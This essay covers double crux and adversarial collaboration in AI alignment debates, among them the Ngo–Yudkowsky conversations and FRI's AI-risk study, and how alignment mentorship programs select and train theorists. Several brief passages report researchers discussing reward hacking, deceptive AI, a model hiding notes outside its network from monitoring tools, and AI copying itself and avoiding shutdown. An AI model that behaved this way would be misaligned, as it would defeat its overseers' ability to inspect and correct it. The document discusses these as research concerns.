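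Sabien's procedure has five steps. Two people find something they disagree about, even if they only differ in how confident they are. They make the disagreement specific by defining their terms and choosing test cases, preferably about what to do. Each then lists what would change their mind, and they compare lists to find a belief they disagree about that is a crux for both. They imagine the answer going each way to check that their minds would change. Finally, they repeat the process with the shared crux as the new question, ideally until they reach something they can look up or test. Sabien considers the process a success if both people accept the same if-then statements, such as that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't.

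In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Eli Tyre, who has taught the method for CFAR more than anyone else, reduces the search to four questions from a facilitator. His example is deliberately silly. Barbra opposes tea because she thinks it causes cancer. The facilitator checks that he has understood her, then asks whether she would accept tea if it didn't cause cancer. She would. He asks Alex, who loves tea, whether he thinks it causes cancer, and whether he would turn against it if it did. Alex answers no and then yes, so they have a double crux. In real conversations, each question can take fifteen minutes, and Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours. (His facilitator steers the conversation much more than Wentworth's does.)

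A belief can pass this test without being much use. One of Tyre's trainees argued about whether advertising does more harm than good, and the double crux turned out to be how bad its harms are, which is nearly the same question. Another reader noted that a crux need not be the reason for a belief. Someone who distrusts an AI company because he thinks AI is dangerous might worry less about AI if the company proved careful, but his original reasons for worrying would remain.

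### A disagreement about theory, worked through

Suppose a theorist thinks theory done now will probably apply to future AI systems, and an experimenter doubts it. To make their disagreement specific, they discuss whether a mentee should spend the next year extending one result, the theorem about when two minds' concepts translate into each other, or studying trained networks.

The theorist would change her mind if dangerous AI arrived before anyone could use the theorem, or if it turned out to rely on a huge collection of special tricks, with no general concepts for the theorem to describe. The experimenter would change his mind if the concepts inside capable networks met the theorem's conditions, or if a theorist used the theorem to predict something about a network that surprised him.

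Both lists include the question of whether networks' concepts come closer to meeting the conditions as the networks become more capable. She believes they do, and he disagrees. When they check the if-then statements, she agrees that if she is wrong, the mentee should study networks. He starts to agree that if she is right, the mentee should extend the theorem, but hesitates because the work might still take too long. This is a second crux, and they write it down separately.

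They then ask how anyone could find out. He suggests measuring how closely the conditions hold in increasingly large networks. She says she wouldn't change her mind if the errors didn't shrink, because all the networks might still be too weak. They are now arguing about whether present networks are a guide to future ones, which is close to where they started. A facilitator could ask her what a network would have to be able to do before its failure to meet the conditions counted against her view. If she names a task, they have a test, though they may have to wait for a network that can do it. If she can't, she has learned that her opinion doesn't depend on experiments of this kind, and the experimenter can stop proposing them.

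### Ngo's request for predictions

In 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of debates on the chat service Discord, which MIRI published as the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. Soares moderated the first debate, and he and Ngo wrote summaries as it went along. Christiano, Shah, Karnofsky and others joined later. MIRI made few edits to the logs beyond fixing typos and some confusing sentences. The participants followed no set procedure. In a follow-up chat with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky said that they had been "very much winging it".

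Much of the argument was about what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, which means forecasting what might happen, looking for obstacles and searching for ways around them. He thinks any plan with a large enough effect on the world requires it, and that this is a large part of what makes advanced AI dangerous. According to a reader's summary on Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky defended consequentialism as a useful abstraction that applies to the real world, while Ngo thought it was wrong, or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed.

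Ngo asked for impressive predictions that the theory had made in advance. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), includes the replies. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating two kinds of idea as one. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it led to the prediction that Neptune existed. Probability theory is more like a tool, and nobody expects that kind of discovery from it. For a tool, Yudkowsky thought the right question was how we know that some part of the world resembles it. He imagined someone demanding that Newton prove the worth of calculus by producing something valuable with it, as alchemists had tried to do, instead of asking how Newton knew his equations fitted the planets.

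Ngo agreed to stop using the word "powerful", but said he first wanted to know whether the abstraction made sense at all. He compared it to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity. If Soros says that the theory predicts some event, Ngo can't tell whether it does or whether the theory is vague enough to fit anything. Ngo thought a full explanation would be the best remedy, but because that was difficult, he had asked for predictions as a backup, much as we might ask someone to bet on a claim. He also asked Yudkowsky to credit him with at least a more interesting error than naive worship of science.

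Yudkowsky and Ngo had been answering different questions. Yudkowsky defended the kind of theory he had, while Ngo was unsure what the theory was. During the exchange, they separated the question of whether the concept is well defined from the question of whether real AI resembles it, and Ngo gave up a misleading word. But he got neither an explanation nor a prediction. In another log, they reached a similar point when discussing the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to explain his model directly, and Ngo had to ask him how they should proceed.

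Yudkowsky is right that probability theory doesn't need a successful prediction like that of Neptune, but anyone can learn its axioms, and two students who apply them to the same dice will get the same answer. A mentor can check whether people apply a mentee's concept this consistently without predicting anything about future AI. The mentee could explain the concept to two colleagues, and the mentor could then ask each of them separately which of ten systems it applies to, such as a chess program, a thermostat and a language model writing a recipe. If their answers often differ, the concept isn't yet clear enough to support an argument. If they agree, the concept may be clear but still irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous.

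### Shah's summary and the missing crux

Rohin Shah summarized the debate for the Alignment Newsletter and emailed his draft to Ngo and Yudkowsky before publishing it. Shah and Yudkowsky then corrected the draft over several emails, with Ngo's help.

Shah had described one argument as Yudkowsky's main one, and Yudkowsky objected that he had chosen his answers to suit Ngo's questions. Shah then asked, in effect, whether the argument was a crux. He wanted to know if refuting it would change Yudkowsky's overall view a lot, or hardly at all because Yudkowsky had other reasons. Shah said that without an answer, he would just call it Yudkowsky's argument in this dialogue. The published summary in *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022) uses nearly those words, so Shah probably never got a clear answer.

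The next dispute was about the idea that fairly weak AI could save the world by doing alignment research. Shah had written that Yudkowsky found this plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't plausible, because an AI that could do such work would be dangerous for that reason, and asking for a safe one was like asking for water that isn't wet. Shah pointed out that he had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of the more plausible miracles. Ngo couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky was rejecting the idea, which he was, or Shah's account of it. Ngo also objected to Shah's term "narrow AI", because Ngo had meant any system without world-destroying intelligence and agency, including a general AI that only answers questions.

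Shah considered this question a major crux and wished the debate, which was long and moderated, had focused more on it. He expected AI systems' rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to the planning that worried Yudkowsky, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, there may be a long period in which AI can help with alignment research without being able to take over.

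In the chat that followed, Yudkowsky claimed that people are optimistic about AI because they describe it too abstractly. Someone who proposes an AI that "just helps humans" may imagine it designing nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. This is similar to Ngo's complaint about consequentialism, since each man thought the other side's concepts were vague enough to support whatever it wanted to say. Both could be right, and a mentor could test both complaints by having each side describe one system and keep to that description.

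### Christiano and Alfour on feedback

In December 2022 Paul Christiano had a similar discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an alignment company. They disagreed about whether alignment researchers can get good feedback on their work at all.

Alfour argued that concepts such as intelligence and corrigibility are too big to study directly. He thought people are bad at breaking such concepts into parts without a lot of quantitative feedback, at creating that feedback, and at agreeing on abstract questions. So he expected researchers to struggle to predict when an AI would change in ways that made their safety techniques fail.

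Christiano replied that researchers can test techniques on models that aren't yet dangerous. He thought they could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted, and measure whether a remedy works. He gave better than even odds that they could also study deceptive AI, if it turns out to be a problem. He added that they could choose techniques that have no reason to fail just when AI becomes catastrophic.

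Alfour thought there would be such a reason. Models in the real world might take notes on the internet, and tools that look for information inside a network would miss anything the model had stored elsewhere. So a possible double crux for them is whether techniques that work in the laboratory will stop working at about the time AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe. But answering that in advance would require the kind of feedback they disagreed about.

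Christiano and Alfour may each be right about a different kind of work. Christiano's examples are techniques, which pass or fail a test. Alfour was also talking about concepts, and a mentee in conceptual research works mostly on those.

Christiano expected 5 to 50 percent of total investment to go to alignment, and Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent. Their disagreement seemed measurable, but it was partly about what the word "alignment" covers. Christiano suspected that Alfour wouldn't count much of the spending as real alignment work, and Alfour agreed.

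They also cleared up a misunderstanding. In Christiano's plan, one AI proposes plans and another helps people evaluate them. Alfour doubted that the evaluator could keep up. Christiano kept asking why the planner would be able to handle new situations if the evaluator couldn't, and found that Alfour hadn't realized both would be parts of one model and see the same data. Alfour then worried instead that even a well-aligned model could become part of a larger system of tools and other AIs that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that the techniques they had discussed wouldn't help with that. They ended with a clearer disagreement than the one they started with.

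### What mentees can learn from the transcripts

A finished paper presents an argument after its author has repaired it. In a transcript, a mentee can see the misunderstandings that made repairs necessary and the questions nobody answered. A reader of Shah's newsletter wouldn't know that he had asked how much depended on Yudkowsky's argument. ARC's report on the diamond also contains a dialogue, but the same people wrote both sides, so misunderstandings don't last long. Kwa's dialogue about his year at MIRI is closer to the debates, since Soares and the team gave different accounts of the same events.

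Transcripts can also show how people treat new evidence. Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing about how smoothly AI would progress when Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play. He thought this result, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view as applied to current AI. He added that nobody could say how big the jump was without knowing how much play an earlier program would have needed, and that he was having trouble finding this out. In the same log, he had also offered another result as slight evidence for Christiano's view.

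A mentee could practice by covering each reply, writing his own, and comparing the two. The feedback is quick, but it rewards him for sounding like Yudkowsky or Christiano whether or not they are right. Written dialogues may also make experts look more stubborn than they are. Tyre notes that people used to speaking in public resist admitting that one claim is a crux for another, because a casual reader may think they have endorsed it.

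The clearest accounts of how to teach these skills come from CFAR's trainings rather than alignment mentorships. Tyre usually has beginners practice as facilitators, because it is hard to steer a conversation while examining your own beliefs. In another exercise, people take statements of the form "A because B" and ask whether they would stop believing A if they stopped believing B. A mentor can use this exercise on any page of a mentee's draft.

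Mentors can also copy the formats of the MIRI debates. After spending much of the debate "poking" at Yudkowsky's views, Ngo wrote up his own in a shared document, and others commented in the margin. A mentee who is good at criticizing the mentor's views may also need to write up their own. Shah's emails suggest a test of understanding, in which the mentee summarizes the mentor's position and the mentor corrects it line by line. Even Shah needed several corrections, so a mentee probably won't pass on the first attempt.

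One reader of Sabien's chapter had seen people double crux about something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, although none of them knew medicine. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have consulted a textbook. Two mentees who argue about whether networks form plans could easily make the same mistake.

### Whether structured disagreement converges

Sabien admits that nobody had formally studied double crux when he wrote the chapter. Researchers know more about a related method, adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* that opposing scientists using this method jointly design decisive tests. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had tried it whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. About 34 percent reported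 some change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. One said the studies had shown when his intuition held and when his collaborator's did. These are self-reports, and the participants had experiments to argue about, unlike researchers working without empirical feedback.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried something similar on AI risk, where no decisive experiment is available. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, describe recruiting 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were all experts on the subject, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours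 on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | in 2450 | in 2045 |

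Many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason for any changes they made. The two groups agreed surprisingly closely about the very long run, and much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go wrong.

FRI also asked participants for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair's estimates, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

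A question can matter to both sides and still not bring them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concerned person's estimate would rise from 20 to 25 percent if METR found the abilities and fall to 15 if it didn't, while the skeptic's would rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent or fall to 0.03. If METR finds them, both people become more worried, but the gap grows from about 20 points to 24. The answer could close the gap completely only if both accepted the same if-then statements, for example that the risk is 25 percent if METR finds the abilities and 0.03 percent if it doesn't. To keep their present estimates, the concerned person would then have to be about 80 percent sure that METR will find them and the skeptic about 99.7 percent sure that it won't, and people who disagree about the year 2100 seldom disagree that strongly about the next few years.

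Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. One reader noticed, though, that the skeptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. The wording of a crux can also be ambiguous. A reader of the report wasn't sure whether one criterion meant that copies of an AI could restart each other or that the AI could break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

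The two groups differed more deeply in what they trusted. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The concerned participants gave many-step arguments more weight, and reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. One reader thought the concerned group had little choice but to rely on such arguments, since nobody can argue from precedent that something unprecedented will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people who have good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough.

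The study was small, and people who had never worked together might do better in person or with more time. But it suggests that a few good conversations are unlikely to settle a disagreement between a mentor and mentee about the long run. Both groups also thought it would be highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds. A mentee who feels the same way may be treating his colleagues' opinions as evidence without checking what they are based on.

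### Guesses about method

In response to Benson-Tilsen's advice to new researchers, a commenter proposed that he hold a public dialogue with someone more optimistic about agent foundations. Benson-Tilsen had compared alignment to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He likened most agent foundations work to mathematicians playing around, which eventually produces the calculus that rockets need but takes far too long. He thought some other kind of work might have a better chance, but neither he nor anyone he knew of could say what it was.

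He was willing to have the dialogue but expected it to be frustrating. He wrote that his view was just a guess about how to do theory, and so "doubly/triply hard to find cruxes about". He would have to say what evidence would show that agent foundations is better than an alternative nobody has described. He also wasn't sure there was a disagreement, because many researchers in the area might agree that their work could take a very long time.

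Sabien's advice to argue about actions may help here. A mentor could ask both people what a particular mentee should do for the next six months. If they give the same answer, the mentee can get started without waiting for them to agree about method. If they don't, each can write down what result, or lack of one, in those six months would change their advice. The mentee will then know when to stop and reconsider, though this won't show who is right about how to solve alignment.

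## Refine, AFFINE and the assessment of aptitude in short programs

A mentor can often check a mentee's proof in an afternoon, but it may take years to find out whether the mentee is a good theorist. Organizers of short programs have to choose participants after a few hours of tests and interviews, then decide a few months later who should get more funding. Refine and AFFINE tried to develop theorists without tying each of them to one mentor's agenda, while most other programs let mentors choose the people they want to work with.

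### Refine's search for new agendas

Adam Shimi ran Refine at Conjecture from August to October 2022. He thought alignment needed many more approaches, and that newcomers rarely found new ones because they picked up their mentors' assumptions while learning the field. He wanted to produce researchers who, like Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy, had their own radically different agendas.

Participants therefore had no assigned mentors with agendas to pass on. They spent two weeks on the philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas and discussed the assumptions and limits of each with Shimi. They then either developed the idea or wrote it up and started on another. Shimi acted as a generalist who could see merits and flaws in almost any approach. Because constant judgment makes people anxious, he planned to evaluate participants only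 when selecting them and after the program ended.

Five people took part in Refine. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi reported that two were pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically different ones. A third was still working out an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment. Shimi scored the program 0 out of 5 against its original aim.

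Shimi was pleased with much else. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Others were critical, but he gave the praise more weight because people in the field are usually negative. This is reasonable if the researchers were as blunt with newcomers as they are with each other.

Shimi blamed recruitment, selection and teaching for the missed target. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for rationalists and effective altruists, so he was unlikely to reach linguists or sociologists. He also thought he should have selected much more strictly for four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment right away, coping with the strain of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these, but each needed to improve on at least one. Few applicants will have all four. Wentworth's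 answer was to train people instead, but three months may be too short to teach someone to cope with years of insecure work.

Shimi had taught mostly by giving feedback and discussing two of his own ideas. In hindsight, he would have started with explicit exercises, a broad tour of existing research, and an effort to find as many holes as possible in models of alignment. He thought this would have saved him much of the work of translating participants' ideas into a relevant form. But an early tour would also have taught them the vocabulary and assumptions that Refine was meant to keep them away from. Even without the tour, all five participants had the same adviser and had discussed the same two ideas.

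Shimi also came to doubt the aim itself. He thought training people to find new directions left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He preferred to work on that question himself and planned no second cohort.

### What zero out of five can establish

If each participant independently has the same probability p of developing a radically new agenda, the probability that all five fail is (1 − p)⁵. This is about 0.05 when p is 0.45, so the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the true success rate is about 45 percent. (The usual two-sided interval goes up to 52 percent.) A program that succeeded with nearly half its participants would be exceptionally good, and Refine's result barely rules it out.

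A realistic success rate would be much lower, since few people have ever started an agenda of this kind. Suppose 2 percent of similar people would start one without the program, and a very good program doubled this to 4 percent. The chance of no successes among five people would be 90 percent without the program and 82 percent with it, so the number of successes is almost no evidence of whether the program helped. Researchers would need about 200 people in each of two programs, or 40 cohorts of Refine's size per program, to distinguish even a 20 percent success rate from a 10 percent one by the usual statistical standards.

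Shimi also made his count only weeks after the program ended. The scientists whom Ma and colleagues studied took about ten years to overtake their peers, and a new agenda may take as long to appear. The 2022 count can't include anything the participants did later. For example, one of the five, Linda Linsefors, was a mentor at AFFINE in 2026, though this isn't evidence of a new agenda. Shimi's observations about recruitment and teaching are more useful than his count, because he had watched five people work for three months.

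### AFFINE's month without required output

AFFINE held its first seminar in a chateau in Hostačov, Czech Republic, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. According to *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, the seminar aimed mainly to give promising newcomers a deep understanding of some large parts of the problem. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* described plans for about 35 participants, followed by an eleven-month fellowship that still needed funding. Thirty people attended the seminar, most with backgrounds in science, engineering or mathematics.

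The organizers promised not to judge participants by what they produced or how many concepts they learned. They thought that programs which expect results within months push newcomers into accepting someone else's framing, because nobody can produce presentable work that quickly without one. The mentee who spent a week defining "goal" could have finished a small experiment in that time if he had let someone else decide what to measure.

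At first, the participants didn't believe the promise and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. One participant recalled that halfway through the month, the organizers called a mandatory session to tell everyone to stop working so hard on presentable output. The organizers thought that stating the goal plainly finally worked. They asked for ambitious theory, nothing empirical, and nothing anyone could make much progress on in a month. They saw it as a sign of success that people kept filling whiteboards instead of reading or writing papers.

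A full whiteboard is also a kind of output, though, and a participant can fill one to impress the organizers. If nobody judges the work, a participant may also go home after a month of lively discussion without knowing whether he is any good at theory.

Participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of ten for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. They rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar and had followed through on most of the plans they made there. The organizers were proud of these figures but warned against giving them much weight.

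Refine's results show why the warning is sensible. All five participants said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, yet Shimi gave it 0 out of 5 on its main aim. AFFINE's figures also lack a comparison group, and a month is early to rate a long-term effect. Participants would report a large effect on their understanding of alignment even if they had only become more confident about it. The number of people participants were still in touch with is more reliable, because it describes something they did.

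The organizers could test participants' understanding without judging the work they produced during the month. They could ask each participant to find flaws in one unfamiliar alignment plan on the first day and another on the last, reversing the order of the plans for half the group. Readers who didn't know which answers came first could then compare them.

### Learning from other participants

AFFINE's organizers distrusted the usual pairing of one mentor with one mentee because they thought there were too few good mentors and that working under a mentor discourages the independence they wanted to foster. So they built an app where participants could list topics they were willing to explain and others could book sessions with them. The organizers believed that preparing an explanation makes people rethink the subject, and reported that participants learned mostly from each other.

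Peer teaching can expose vagueness quickly. A participant who thinks he understands a theorem may find that he can't answer the first question about it, and he may admit this more readily to another newcomer than to a mentor who could recommend him for a job. But the listener is much less likely to notice when a clear explanation is about the wrong thing.

For example, someone might explain natural latents using only the mediation condition and forget the redundancy condition. If the listener repeats this accurately to a third person, all three have the same wrong definition, and they may take their agreement as a sign that it is right. They would find the mistake if they tried to prove the translation theorem or asked someone who had.

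Participants could have asked a mentor, because AFFINE listed 19, though some stayed for only part of the month. The seminar therefore provides little evidence of how thirty newcomers would manage alone. For the next one, the organizers want fewer scheduled activities and more time at the whiteboard. They also plan to introduce the hard problems earlier and hold workshops on skills such as builder-breaker. They want each participant to have a particular mentor for open-ended guidance, which suggests that peer teaching didn't replace everything a mentor does.

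### Which skills AI may leave to people

The organizers also thought AI made their kind of training more urgent. They observed that AI models were getting very good at well-specified problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as those in programming and technical mathematics. They expected models to keep improving faster at research within an existing framing than at finding a framing. Developers can reward a correct proof much more easily than a good question.

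They expect people to hand alignment research over to AI by default. Even if those AI systems were trustworthy, people would struggle to evaluate work they couldn't do themselves, and the systems might overlook what matters philosophically. Progress would then depend on people who understand the problem well enough to find the right questions.

The claim about well-specified problems has good support, including the machine-checked proof about natural latents that Lorell produced with language models. The claim about questions is a forecast, and it could be wrong if, for instance, AI systems learn to choose questions by imitating experienced researchers. People also find it hard to learn this skill, for the same reason that developers find it hard to reward good questions, and the organizers have no measurement showing that a month at a whiteboard teaches it.

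If they are right, a program that selects people for skill at proofs is selecting for something AI can increasingly do. That skill would still be useful, because someone who has never proved anything difficult may not notice when an AI proves a slightly different theorem from the one they needed.

### How mentors choose theorists

MATS's summer 2026 program had 120 places and 100 mentors. Candidates first applied to broad tracks, including theory, and those who passed then applied to particular mentors' streams. ARC hires researchers directly and also mentors some MATS fellows. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, planned a summer program for two to four people but lacked the funding to run it. Dovetail (2025) advertised a fellowship in the mathematics of agent foundations and described it as an extended work trial.

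| | What applicants do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's stream at MATS | Apply to a track, then to the stream | 10 to 12 weeks, usually with one hour alone with Demski and two hours in a group each week |
| ARC | Three-hour test of math and computer science puzzles, half-hour call, day on site | A visit of one to three months, or a job |
| Kosoy's planned program | Several math problems, with about four weeks to solve them | Three months on a project from her list, with weekly calls |
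| Dovetail, 2025 | Two interviews, a project proposal, an hour discussing it | Ten weeks, extended to a year for some |

Demski says that an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. With each skill scored from 0 to 10, someone with 5 in both gets 25, while someone with 8 and 2 gets 16, although both have 10 points in total. He reasons that a philosopher with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which theorems are worth proving. He would still consider an applicant with only one of the skills if they were excellent at it. Assessing philosophical skill depends much more on the assessor's own views than assessing mathematical skill, which a test can measure.

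ARC's hiring process has become more mathematical along with its research. In early 2022, ARC gave candidates a two-hour remote interview and a day on site, preferred a longer trial where possible, and wanted people who had thought a lot about alignment. The later version begins with the puzzles and doesn't require prior work on alignment. ARC said in 2023 that the puzzles were generally easier than those in mathematical olympiads. It was looking for research ability rather than skill at self-contained problems under time pressure, but found research ability very hard to assess. A visit of up to three months gives it better evidence, and it expects a third to a half of visitors to join full-time. It hires people without a visit only if they have a clear research record.

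Kosoy required experience in proving original theorems. On the page for her earlier stream, MATS also asks for experience in turning vague ideas into rigorous mathematics. Formalizing ideas in this way is close to theorists' daily work, but an applicant can solve a well-posed problem without showing any ability to do it.

The proposal that Dovetail asks applicants to write comes closer to testing that skill. Applicants come up with possible projects in the second interview, then spend six to ten hours reading and thinking before they write the proposal. Dovetail pays them £200 for it. In the last interview, Dovetail can ask why they chose one version of the question over another. The next fellowship will also last ten weeks and include a paid proposal, but only UK residents can apply, according to *Research Fellowship (2026)*, a listing with AI-generated text.

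### How much ten weeks can show

Dovetail learned from its first fellowship that such work starts slowly. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, 14 people applied, and the leader interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth fellow came from an earlier project. The fellows worked about 1,000 hours in total, a little over six full-time weeks each. They wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers.

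The leader concluded that it takes about three months to introduce people to the field. In the next advertisement, Dovetail estimated that fellows need six weeks to learn enough concepts to see how they relate to the research problems, and said that results usually take longer than ten weeks. That would leave a fellow about four weeks for research before Dovetail decides whether to extend the fellowship. In that time, Dovetail can see how quickly someone learns and whether they are pleasant to work with, but seldom whether they chose a worthwhile problem.

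The leader also acknowledged being a limited judge of the fellows, having produced no result in three years of research and being unable to keep up with four people working on different projects. An assessor who can't follow a project will tend to judge how the fellow talks about it. The leader regretted not having the fellows present their work to the group early on, which might have helped them understand each other's projects better.

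### Slow thinkers, poor explainers and people who disagree

A three-hour test favors people who think fast. Gillen and Harwood spent about 20 hours on the broken proof about natural latents before they found the flaw, so they would have failed a three-hour test on it. Kosoy's four weeks give slow thinkers a better chance but take up more of applicants' time. One reader pointed out that applying took a lot of time and asked to see the list of projects first, and Kosoy added some examples. Long take-home tests also make it easier for applicants to get help from an AI. MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of an application unless the instructions allow it, and monitors for such use.

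In *MATS Models*, Wentworth writes that a résumé is a decent guide to experimental skill and a writing sample is a decent guide to skill at explaining, but that theory skills are the hardest to recognize because would-be theorists usually explain their ideas badly. An interviewer may therefore be unable to tell a good idea from a muddled one. Dovetail's leader came to think that writing skill is largely independent of research skill, although half of the fellows' posts were explanations.

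An interviewer could act as a facilitator, as in Wentworth's teams, until the applicant accepts a summary of the idea. This would take at least an hour per applicant and would work best if a second person judged the idea afterward.

People who disagree with the assessor may fail without making any mistake. Dovetail's first fellowship turned down some applicants because their interests weren't close enough to the leader's. This is reasonable for a mentor who wants to be useful, but if every mentor does it, someone with a new approach won't find one. MATS told applicants for winter 2026 to apply to every stream that interested them, and each mentor judges mainly by the application to their own stream. If each mentor had a 30 percent chance of recognizing a particular person's talent, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would recognize it would be 83 percent with five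 mentors and 51 percent with two. Theorists gain less from applying to several streams because they have few suitable mentors to choose from, and those mentors often share assumptions.

Some people who disagree never apply. In 2023, a reader of an ARC job advertisement wrote that ARC's main paper had presented open problems without showing that anyone needed the answers. As far as the reader could tell, the main reason to drop other work and join was deference to a vision that ARC hadn't yet explained. An ARC researcher called this view reasonable and hoped to publish a better explanation. Until then, ARC was likely to attract people who trusted its judgment or didn't mind working on problems without knowing why they mattered.

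Matt MacDermott, who works on agent foundations, has suggested a way to avoid guessing which beginners will become theorists. A program could find academics who have done good theoretical work in a related field and pair each with a junior alignment researcher as an assistant. The assistant would know objections that are familiar only within alignment, such as that a trained system may not pursue the reward it was trained on. Nora Ammann, who discussed the idea with him, had seen experts become absorbed in puzzles about agency that had little to do with AI risk. So a program that recruits experts would still have to judge which questions they are likely to choose.

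### The missing follow-up

To find out which selection methods work, programs would have to record their assessment of each applicant and compare it with how the applicant had done years later. A reader asked Shimi whether anyone had statistics on programs meant to produce conceptual researchers, and he didn't know of any. MATS reports that its alumni have joined organizations such as Anthropic and MIRI and have founded a research lab. Kosoy said that one scholar from her winter 2022 group got a long-term position working on her agenda. These are successes, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many others tried.

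Ratings at the end of a program don't provide the missing measure of aptitude. In one earlier MATS cohort, mentors rated how strongly they believed each scholar should get support to continue, and the average was 8.1 out of 10. In recent cohorts, MATS has accepted roughly 80 percent of the fellows who applied for an extension. The mentors who give such ratings often chose the scholars themselves.

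Personnel psychologists usually measure the value of a selection test by its correlation with later performance, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect. Suppose a test for theorists had a correlation of 0.4 (an invented figure), and test scores and later performance both followed bell curves. About 63 percent of the applicants in the top half of the test would then be in the top half as researchers, compared with 50 percent if the program had chosen at random. Such a test would help a program with many places, but the program would still misjudge many individuals.

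A program would also have difficulty discovering that the test was this good, because it normally sees the later work only of the people it accepted. If it accepts the top fifth, everyone it can follow did well on the test, and the correlation among them falls from 0.4 to about 0.2. The program would need to follow nearly 200 of them to be reasonably sure that the correlation wasn't zero.

A program could learn more by filling its last few places by lottery among the applicants it finds hardest to separate, then tracking everyone who entered. After five years, readers who didn't know who had won could compare the two groups' work, which would show whether the program itself had helped. MATS (2026) now runs three cohorts a year, so it could collect cases faster than anyone else, although only some of its fellows are theorists. Smaller programs such as Dovetail would have to pool their records,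 which would require them to agree first on what counts as good theoretical work.
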